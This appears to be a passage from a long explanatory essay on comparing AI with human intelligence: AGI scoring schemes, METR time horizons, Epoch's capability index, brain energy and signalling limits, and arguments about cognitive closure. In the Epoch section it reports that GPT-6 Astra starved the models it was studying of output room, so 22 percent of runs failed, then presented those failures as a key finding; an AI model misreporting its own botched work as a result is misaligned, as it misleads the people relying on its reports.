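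An ordinary sum treats that zero as a loss of ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the sum with a family of averages, including the geometric mean, that penalize weak spots more or less heavily. A system that scores 100 percent on one ability and 0 on another has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 0, while a system that scores 50 on both gets 50 either way. Averaged over the whole family, GPT-5's score falls from 57 to about 24. The argument for the penalty is that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning. That is true of people but less clear for a machine, since a person or another program may cover for its weakness.

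A deeper problem is that the borrowed theory groups abilities by how they vary together in people. Someone with a large vocabulary tends to reason well too, so a vocabulary score is also weak evidence of reasoning ability. The same abilities need not go together in a language model. Aguilera Briones points out that whether the adapted questions measure the same property in machines is an open problem, and that testing people cannot resolve it.

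Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also divides the mind into ten faculties, but different ones, including attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. It also proposes a different method, which is to give each test to a representative sample of adults and place the machine within the spread of their scores, separately for each faculty. The result is a profile, so nobody has to decide how much memory should count relative to arithmetic. This is a better use of a human baseline than a pass mark set by experts, although it would take a lot of testing. DeepMind published the framework without scores and launched a competition to build tests for the faculties that existing benchmarks cover worst.

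### Both sides of the argument over whether it has arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level intelligence. *Does AI Already Have Human-Level Intelligence? The Evidence Is Clear* defines general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability, with ordinary people as the standard for how much is enough. They reasoned that no person is good at everything, and that children and Einstein both have general intelligence, in different degrees. A machine therefore doesn't have to be perfect, work as people do, or match the best expert in every field. Their evidence included success in the Turing test and gold-medal results in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they complained that critics ask more of machines than of each other.

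Nine months later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported an apparently opposite result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard for an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the grading criteria, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

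The first full round of the test, in October, used earlier models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centers. Each model got a workspace and a Google account, roughly what a new hire would get, and had one attempt without help. The two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warned that this doesn't mean automation is two-thirds complete, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to write that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

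The San Diego group and Epoch can both be right. The San Diego group compares machines with people in general across many subjects, while Epoch compares them with the specialists it hired, on the jobs it hired them to do. Most adults would fail Epoch's tasks too, and its graphic designer might well fail the one on data centers, but by the San Diego standard these failures wouldn't count against their intelligence. Equally, a good exam record doesn't mean that a candidate can do the job.

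The evidence on each side also has weaknesses. Much of the San Diego evidence consists of test results, which have the problems already described. Epoch's tasks are few and come from a single organization. Before the October round, Epoch also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and a test that drops the tasks machines have mastered will keep showing them failing at the rest.

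Once the definitions are clear, one disagreement remains, about whether models can learn from feedback as people do. A new hire who botched the experiment as Astra did would hear about it from a colleague and probably do better the next week. Neither exams nor a single unaided attempt can show whether a model would do the same, and GPT-5 scored zero on this ability.

### When nobody can do the task

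METR's time horizons do without a list of mental faculties. They put every task on one scale, the time it takes a person. The model behind them is fairly simple. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the machine's horizon, the chance that the machine succeeds is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. With β equal to 1, a machine with a two-hour horizon would complete a half-hour task 80 percent of the time and an eight-hour task 20 percent of the time. (Real results are lumpier. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the remainder.)

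*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the nine months after the paper came out, horizons grew roughly sixfold, or doubled about every three and a half months. The tasks had to get longer to keep up, and timing people on long tasks is expensive. By January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

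METR's November 2026 update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds tasks that require judgment, on which the models did worse. METR's researchers asked the models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

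One option is to infer human times for tasks that nobody has timed. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives each task a difficulty score based on which models solve which tasks. It then uses METR's tasks to fit a straight line between that score and the logarithm of human time, and estimates the missing times from the line. This depends on the relationship being linear, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it isn't. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for machines, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the relationship isn't linear in the range where there are measurements, there is little reason to trust a straight line for tasks that would take people 500 years.

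Some tasks have no known human completion time. Mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for generations without solving it, so their efforts give only a lower limit on the time needed. Statisticians can use such limits, as with the failed attempts in METR's data, but only if some people eventually succeed. A proof described as "300 years of work" could be imagined as the work of one long-lived mathematician with a perfect memory or of successive mathematicians who pass on detailed notes, and they would need different amounts of time. METR has the same difficulty with much shorter tasks, because it isn't clear whether a machine with a three-year horizon should get the feedback from a manager that a person would get in three years.

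Human time also can't rank two machines that can both do everything people do, though it can show how close a machine is to that point. METR's note on the limitations of time horizons mentions a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, because it could do whatever people can do, however long they take. A far better system would have an infinite horizon too, so the measure couldn't distinguish between them.

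### Scales without a human anchor

Epoch's Capabilities Index uses almost the same curve as METR, with the people taken out. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the published results at once. A benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. Each rating depends on the other, but exam boards use the same approach to compare students who sat different papers, and it works as long as the papers overlap. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

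Such an index doesn't require a person who can do the tasks, so it can keep rising after people can no longer serve as the comparison. If Epoch fits it to one subject at a time, it also shows how a model's ability varies between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. By late October, GPT-6 Astra's overall score was 169.

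It is less clear how well the index predicts a model's usefulness for work outside the benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

Another approach describes the difficulty of each question directly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, specialized knowledge or reasoning about quantities. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has written descriptions of the levels up to 5 and beyond. A language model used the descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike an average score, the profile of a system's abilities across the scales can explain a failure. For example, a system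 may miss a chemistry question because it lacks the chemistry or because it loses track of a long calculation. The profile also helps predict how the system will do on new questions. Because people wrote the descriptions, the scales still reflect a human idea of what is demanding.

José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on these scales, has long wanted to remove even that. Universal psychometrics, the project he set out with David Dowe and M. Victoria Hernández-Lloreda in 2014, aims to measure the abilities of any system that can interact with a test, whether animal, human, machine or a group of them. It would define a task's difficulty in terms of computation. One proposal takes each acceptable solution, adds its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps needed to run and check it, and uses the smallest total. If the best solution is a 20-bit program that takes about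 a thousand steps, the difficulty is around 20 + 10 = 30, and a systematic search would find the program after something like 2^30 steps, or about a billion. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, this one includes running time, and it is based on how hard the solution is to find rather than how complicated the environment is.

*Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports an early trial in which people and Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm from the 1980s, took the same test, which used environments generated by short programs. The two did about equally well. The researchers questioned the test rather than conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. That was surely sensible, but it means they used their existing beliefs about humans to check a test whose scale wasn't based on human performance. It isn't clear what could be used for that check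 with systems far more capable than people.

### The case for keeping people in

For many purposes, the comparison with humans is the one that matters. An employer deciding whether to use a machine wants to know if its work is as good as the work she now pays for, and she can't learn that from an index score of 166. Epoch's discarded charting task is a small example. Once a model could usually meet the standard for an employee, Epoch began to automate that step of its own work.

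The Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the machine's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects done at least as well as the professional's rose from 2.5 percent, when the index began, to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5.

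Rules use the comparison for similar reasons, and their terms would be hard to define in bits. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 set one of its thresholds at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Until OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal in April 2026, payments between them depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which its charter defines by comparison with human workers.

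Machines with uneven abilities don't pass the human level all at once. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and put one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that model to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that are getting harder to describe. If a definition requires even the weakest ability to reach the human level, the others will be far past any person by the time a machine meets it. The first system to score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure will not resemble a well-educated adult. So a threshold for a particular job is useful, but a single threshold for the whole mind will probably be reached too late to warn anyone about abilities that passed the human level years earlier.

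Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to inferring ability from a test score. In *How Do We Know How Smart AI Systems Are?* (2023), she argued that models may have seen the test questions in training, may fail when the wording changes, and may rely on shortcuts. She had tested the effect of rewording in 2023, after a professor reported that ChatGPT did well on a business school exam. Mitchell wrote a new version of one question that tested the same idea, and ChatGPT got it wrong. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found a shortcut in BERT, a language model that had come within three points of untrained people on a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT was using giveaway words such as "not", and when they balanced those words across right and wrong answers, it did no better than chance.

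Today's models would answer Mitchell's question easily, and a model can't prove an open problem by recalling a memorized answer. Her advice to change the questions and check whether the model can still do the task still applies to ordinary benchmarks.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the comparison goes wrong earlier, in how we define human intelligence. In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argued that machines look superhuman only after we have reduced human intelligence to completing tasks, often ones that someone will pay for. That leaves out much of what people do with their minds, such as caring how things turn out and taking responsibility for a judgment. She worries that people will come to see themselves as slow and unreliable versions of machines.

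Better tests won't answer Vallor's objection, because it is about what the word "intelligence" should cover. The objection also doesn't refute the narrower claims. The claim that Fable 5.2 edits a film as well as a professional does, for example, is about the quality of the film. If it is true, the professional may lose the contract whether or not the machine cares how the film turns out.

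## What biology says about the brain's limits

The limits on how well people do at a task are partly physical. The brain runs on little energy, sends signals slowly and has to fit inside a skull. A machine need not share any of these constraints, so if they explain where human ability stops, a machine could go further.

### The brain as a device

Neuroscientists usually say the human brain has 86 billion neurons, a figure that comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that with so small a sample, the average for men could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. He could find only one other study that used the same method. The five elderly women's brains in that study averaged 67 billion neurons, and he found no clear explanation for the gap. The method, which *All brains are made of this* describes, is to break up the brain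 in detergent until only the cell nuclei are intact, and then count a sample of them. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses. *A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* puts the number of synapses between 10^14 and 10^15, which is at least a thousand for each neuron. To send a signal, a neuron fires a short electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fiber. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give the average rate in the cortex as a few spikes a second, while a computer chip goes through several billion steps in that time. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, according to Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*

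The fastest nerve fibers carry a spike at about 100 meters a second. (Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the maximum as 120.) Signals in computers travel at around 10^8 meters a second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). The ratio is

$$\frac{10^8 \text{ m/s}}{10^2 \text{ m/s}} = 10^6$$

Even on one of the fastest nerve fibers, a spike takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters long. An electronic signal travels 150 kilometers in that time, so a computer 150 kilometers across could send a signal from one end to the other as quickly as a brain sends one from front to back.

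### How much a person can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that the number seven recurred in two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone or saw a mark on a line and had to identify which of several it was. They did well with a few alternatives but began to confuse them as the number approached seven. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives the average capacity in such experiments as about 2.5 bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 2.5 bits is enough to distinguish five or six alternatives. In the other, people repeated back a list of digits or words, and most managed about seven. This led to the familiar claim, which *Artificial Stupidity* repeats, that working memory (what a person can keep in mind while thinking) holds seven items, plus or minus two.

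Miller knew that an item could be almost anything. His colleague Sidney Smith learned to repeat back about 40 binary digits by turning each group of digits into a single number. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that this kind of grouping, along with silent rehearsal, had inflated the figure of seven. In experiments he collected that made both difficult, people kept three to five items, or about four. In some, people saw a set of colored squares for a fraction of a second. In others, they repeated a word aloud while trying to remember a list, or the list stopped without warning. Some psychologists now doubt that memory has a fixed number of slots, and think it divides a limited resource among whatever it is holding. Either way the limit is severe, and people get around it mainly by writing things down.

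### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimated how fast people turn information into behavior. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignore differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so at five characters a word the rate is

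$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits/s}$$

How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that people take information in as slowly as they type it out, so the typist's fingers may not be the bottleneck. In 2023 Tommy Cherry looked at a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. One memory champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second. Another learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so the figure of ten is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

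The nervous system can carry information far faster than this. The cone cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex about 10. Meister told The Transmitter that there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex, which helps make decisions, needs a billion neurons.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". The rate also depends on the unit. Speech carries about 39 bits a second by its sounds but only about 13 by its words, according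 to figures in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025).

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure covers only high-level choices. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube is a single choice, but it takes many muscles and constant correction by touch and sight.

The measure also leaves out the thinking behind a choice. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so naming one takes about five bits. A program that plays one move a minute therefore puts out less than 0.1 bits a second, even if it examines billions of positions to choose each move. The estimate is good evidence of how fast people can take in facts they can report and act on them, but weak evidence of how much work the brain does in between.

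If people learn at about ten bits a second, a brain never comes close to filling up. Zheng and Meister put the upper limit on its storage at 5 × 10^14 bits, based on 10^14 synapses at about five bits each. A person who learned nonstop at that rate for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. Brain implants may not speed up communication much. Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would still communicate at about ten bits a second through a high-bandwidth link to a computer, which is how he described the purpose of his company Neuralink. Jiang is more cautious, because an implant could bypass slow or damaged muscles and nobody has measured how fast plans form inside the head.

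### Why brains stopped growing

The most obvious reason people don't have more neurons is food. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose group produced the figure of 86 billion, found that a brain's energy use rises roughly in proportion to its number of neurons, a result that *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses to estimate the power of a mouse's brain. By that rule, a person with twice as many neurons would need another 20 watts, or about 400 extra calories a day, and the brain would use a third of the body's energy instead of a fifth. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a great ape living on raw food could not eat for enough hours a day to support both its large body and a human number of neurons. She thinks that cooking, which makes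 food easier to digest, removed this limit for our ancestors, although when cooking began is disputed.

Her work also suggests that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and not a new design. In rodents, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh more than 30 kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so far more of them fit in a skull.

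Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's large head has to pass through the mother's pelvis, and walking upright works best with a narrow one. Human brains partly get around this by doing most of their growing after birth.

Larger brains also need longer wiring. Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, and so has eight times the volume and eight times as many neurons. A signal between its far ends must travel twice as far, so it has to go twice as fast to arrive in the same time. In insulated nerve fibers, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, so the fiber must also be twice as thick. Doubling both the length and the thickness of a fiber makes it take up eight times as much space. If every neuron had such a fiber, the wiring would need 64 times as much space in a brain only eight times as large.

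Real brains avoid this by keeping most connections short. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* explains that wiring takes energy to maintain and to use, and that the energy needed to send a signal depends on how far it travels. Jiang describes a proposal by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki and colleagues that a small number of thick, fast fibers make up for the extra distance in large brains. This would help explain why brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume.

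In 2012 Michel Hofman, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, estimated that a human-type brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times its present size, and would become less efficient beyond that. The estimate extends trends well past any living primate, so it is a rough guide at best. If it is even approximately right, the human brain is smaller than the size at which its processing capacity would peak.

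### What evolution left undone

Evolution gives a general reason to doubt that a brain is easy to improve. If a small chemical change could improve memory without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already, so most improvements probably have hidden drawbacks.

Some of these drawbacks appear within a single task. Attention helps up to a point, but a person who concentrates too long on one approach is slow to try another. Stimulant drugs fit this pattern. In a 2005 experiment, modafinil improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher ones. In a 2009 test of word associations, amphetamines helped people who had been doing badly and hurt people who had been doing well. Other drawbacks affect a different ability. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognizing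 faces, because every change of expression made a face look different to him. This is a single case, but the drug results suggest that strengthening one trait of a normal brain often has drawbacks.

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this argument into a test. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why people have not already evolved it, and they trust the proposal more if there is a good answer. One good answer is that conditions have changed. A brain that needed an extra 400 calories a day could have been fatal in a lean year on the savanna, but a large sandwich would supply them today, and surgeons can now deliver a baby whose head is too big for the pelvis. Another is that evolution did not select for the traits we want. A talent for number theory, for example, does little to increase how many descendants a person has. Finally, evolution may have had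 no way to produce the enhancement. It works by small changes to existing bodies, each of which has to leave a living animal, and no series of such changes has produced copper wiring.

The last answer matters most for machines. The argument from trade-offs gives good reason to distrust a pill marketed as improving memory, but it covers only changes to a brain made of cells. Just by using wires, engineers can send signals a million times faster than nerves do, which no mutation could achieve.

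### How much computing equals a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer. The method he trusts most counts the operations a computer would need to imitate the brain's signaling. If each of 10^14 synapses receives one spike a second, and calculating a spike's effect takes ten arithmetic operations, the total is 10^15 operations a second. Other assumptions give a range from 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

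Other estimates are much higher. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms for biologically loyal AI*, from January 2026, treats proteins and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) as computing units. A brain has 10^11 cells with at least 10^7 such units in each, or at least 10^18 in total. Even if each unit performed only one operation a second, the total rate would be at least a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. But most of these molecules may just be keeping the cell alive, so predicting what the brain does may not require tracking them all.

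Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough raw computing power to match the human brain. The chip alone doesn't provide human abilities, and Carlsmith had explained why hardware wouldn't be enough.

Machines mainly lack the right software, which nobody knows how to copy from a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

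Machine learning gets around this by training software instead of copying it, but training takes a lot of computation. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Memory can also run out before computing power does. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large simulation of a brain, could not store the strengths of all its synapses and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

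### Learning from less

The brain's biggest advantage is that it can learn from very little data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on that much text or less. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. That is roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child hears. The comparison is a little unfair, since Qwen3 also learned 119 languages and dialects and a good deal of programming. But even a child who heard a thousand times as many words as usual would have heard far fewer than Qwen3 was trained on.

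Part of the gap comes from how people train the models. In BabyLM's first round, in 2023, the winners outscored some models trained on trillions of words, though mostly on tests of grammar and comprehension that are much easier than holding a conversation. In 2024 the organizers found that scores closely tracked the amount of computing used, and for 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text. Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with unlimited computing, a model could match a standard one on about a fifth of the data, partly by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. That fivefold saving is impressive, but it closes very little of the 270,000-fold gap.

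Children also see and touch the world, which a count of words leaves out. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second. At twelve waking hours a day, one eye could send the brain up to 800 terabytes by the age of four. The model's 36 trillion tokens of text come to roughly 150 terabytes, so by that count the child has had more data. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be most of the explanation.

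A child may instead start with better ways of learning, which must be compact if they are inherited. Zheng and Meister calculate that the whole human genome holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes, and it has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. If so little information is enough to set up such an efficient learner, today's models probably need so much text because of current training methods, not because of a limit on machines in general.

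The brain's other advantage, its low power, depends on what one compares. In its first twenty years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The chip hours and power rating that Meta published for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 imply about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours for training, roughly what 6,000 such brains use. Answering questions takes much less energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write the answer, but a long task for an AI agent uses far more energy than one prompt.

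### What more hardware would buy

Some recent work suggests that brains are already near a physical limit. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) give what they call a rough estimate that this limit implies a minimum power of about 2.37 watts for a human brain. They compare this with the about 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication, and conclude that the brain is 79 percent efficient.

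If Ma and Guo are right, evolution has left little room to get more out of each watt in a brain that works this way. But at body temperature, 2.37 watts is enough to erase about 8 × 10^20 bits a second, or 800,000 for each of Carlsmith's 10^15 operations. The number is so large because Ma and Guo count each new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal as erasing the old one. A program with the same abilities might not need most of that detail. A limit on efficiency also doesn't restrict size, and a large data center can draw more than a million times as much power as a brain.

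No known law of physics limits intelligence to the human level. Brains stayed small mostly because larger ones need more food, make birth harder and take longer to send signals along slow nerve fibers. It is much harder to infer how much more a larger or faster mind would understand. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Among people, a 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in scores.

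The step from apes to people is a poor basis for predicting what a further increase in neurons would bring. People have more than twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and only people do algebra. But people had brains of about the present size for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down an equation, so much of the difference came from language, writing and teaching. Nobody knows how much the extra neurons alone contributed, and this is only a single step.

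## Whether some truths are closed to the human mind

A bigger or faster brain would presumably do more work, but it might still miss certain truths because of the way it forms ideas. Several philosophers, whom Owen Flanagan named the "new mysterians", think humans have this limit. They hold that some questions about the world have ordinary answers that no human will ever grasp. If they are right, people won't grasp these answers even with more time and effort, but a machine that formed ideas differently might.

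### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* introduced the term "cognitive closure". A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it an understanding of that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, and armadillos to elementary arithmetic. Electrons exist whether or not monkeys can conceive of them, so closure is a fact about the mind and doesn't make the property supernatural.

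A mind can notice a problem it cannot solve. McGinn imagines a mind of the kind David Hume described, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could observe that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an invisible molecule. McGinn thinks people are in the same situation with consciousness. They know that brains produce experiences but have no idea how.

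1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness. Life arose from lifeless matter without a miracle, and consciousness is a later biological development, so it must have a natural explanation too.
2. There are two places to look for P: in one's own experience and in the brain.
3. Introspection can't reveal P. It acquaints a person with her pain but not with the way the pain depends on her neurons, however carefully she attends to it.
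4. Observing the brain can't reveal P either. The senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems able to explain why there is an experience.
5. Nobody can infer P from what the senses present. People form ideas of unobservable things by extending what they observe, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Explaining physical observations only ever calls for more physical properties of that sort.
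6. People are therefore closed to P.

He also argues that a general theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, so anyone who understood it would know what echolocation feels like. But people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have, so they can't know this. He concludes that they can't understand the general theory either.

McGinn concludes, rather cheerfully, that consciousness looks strange only because of the way humans think. In his view it is not a miracle and may even be simple, since it appeared early in evolution. He also denies that more intelligence would help. Descendants with much larger frontal lobes would be no better able to explain consciousness, he writes, if they still formed their ideas of the world through perception and introspection. He leaves open whether any mind could solve the problem, but one that thought about brains as people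 think about numbers, without relying on the senses, might.

McGinn's argument depends mostly on the claim about inference, which is shaky. Physicists have moved far beyond theories about small objects, and an electron's spin is not a miniature version of anything visible. McGinn accepts that good theories can refer to things nobody could perceive, but he thinks we cannot arrive at P this way. His main support is to ask readers to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and to predict that they will fail. But readers in 1800 would also have failed to imagine how matter could carry heredity.

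McGinn also considers introspection and observation separately, while researchers combine them by matching what people report feeling with what a scanner records. He could fairly answer that a list of matches isn't an explanation, but such lists have led to explanations before. Chemists knew the proportions in which elements combine before they had a theory of atoms to explain them.

### Chomsky and Fodor on bounded minds

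McGinn took the idea of closure from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, gives heredity as an example of a problem that nobody had solved before the discovery of the structure of DNA.

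Chomsky's reasoning follows his theory of language. He thinks children learn to speak so quickly because an inborn grammar narrows the languages they have to consider, and that they couldn't pick up a language built on other principles in the same way. He supposes that people also have a "science-forming faculty", and that the same faculty that brings some theories within easy reach puts others out of reach. Chomsky doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries, so his theory doesn't identify which open questions are hopeless.

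Fodor argued that every possible mind, including an alien's or a machine's, will be unable to think some thoughts. Anything that learns must have some structure of its own, since a brick, which has almost none, learns nothing. Any such structure restricts the thoughts a mind can have, so Fodor called the idea of an unbounded mind "just incoherent".

Vlerick accepts that every mind is limited in *how* it can represent the world, but he denies that this limits *what* it can represent. Suppose one creature identifies a square on an eight-by-eight board with two numbers from 1 to 8, while another names a quarter of the board, then a quarter of that quarter, then one of the four squares left in it. Each may be unable to use the other's method, but both can pick out every square, because 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 × 4 both equal 64.

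To reach his conclusion, Fodor must therefore show that some of the thoughts people can't have are about things they can't represent in any other way. This is surely true of patternless rules too long to fit in a brain, but few people would care about those. Fodor relied on a theory that all basic concepts are inborn and that people form new concepts only by combining them. Vlerick responds that a color-blind man can learn which things are red by asking his wife, and that litmus paper lets people identify acids they have no sense organ to detect.

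Reviewing McGinn's work in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*), Fodor described the predicament as being either not smart enough or smart in the wrong way, and added that these may come to the same thing. They differ, though, in that more memory and speed might help with the first problem but wouldn't help with the second.

### What evolution had no reason to provide

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a broader case in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022). He begins by observing that abstract reasoning is rare among animals, while other complicated traits, such as eyes, immune defenses and the ability to follow one voice in a noisy crowd, are common. He thinks the simplest explanation is that "evolutionarily speaking, it is stupid to be smart", because few organs use as much energy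 per gram as the brain, and the benefits of thinking usually don't make up for it.

If thinking uses so many resources, people should have evolved about as much of it as a social omnivore on the African savanna needed. If a complete science requires some mental ability that was no help there and is not a by-product of one that was, people would lack that ability and their science would stay incomplete. Wolpert cites the small capacity of working memory as one example of how limited our evolved abilities are.

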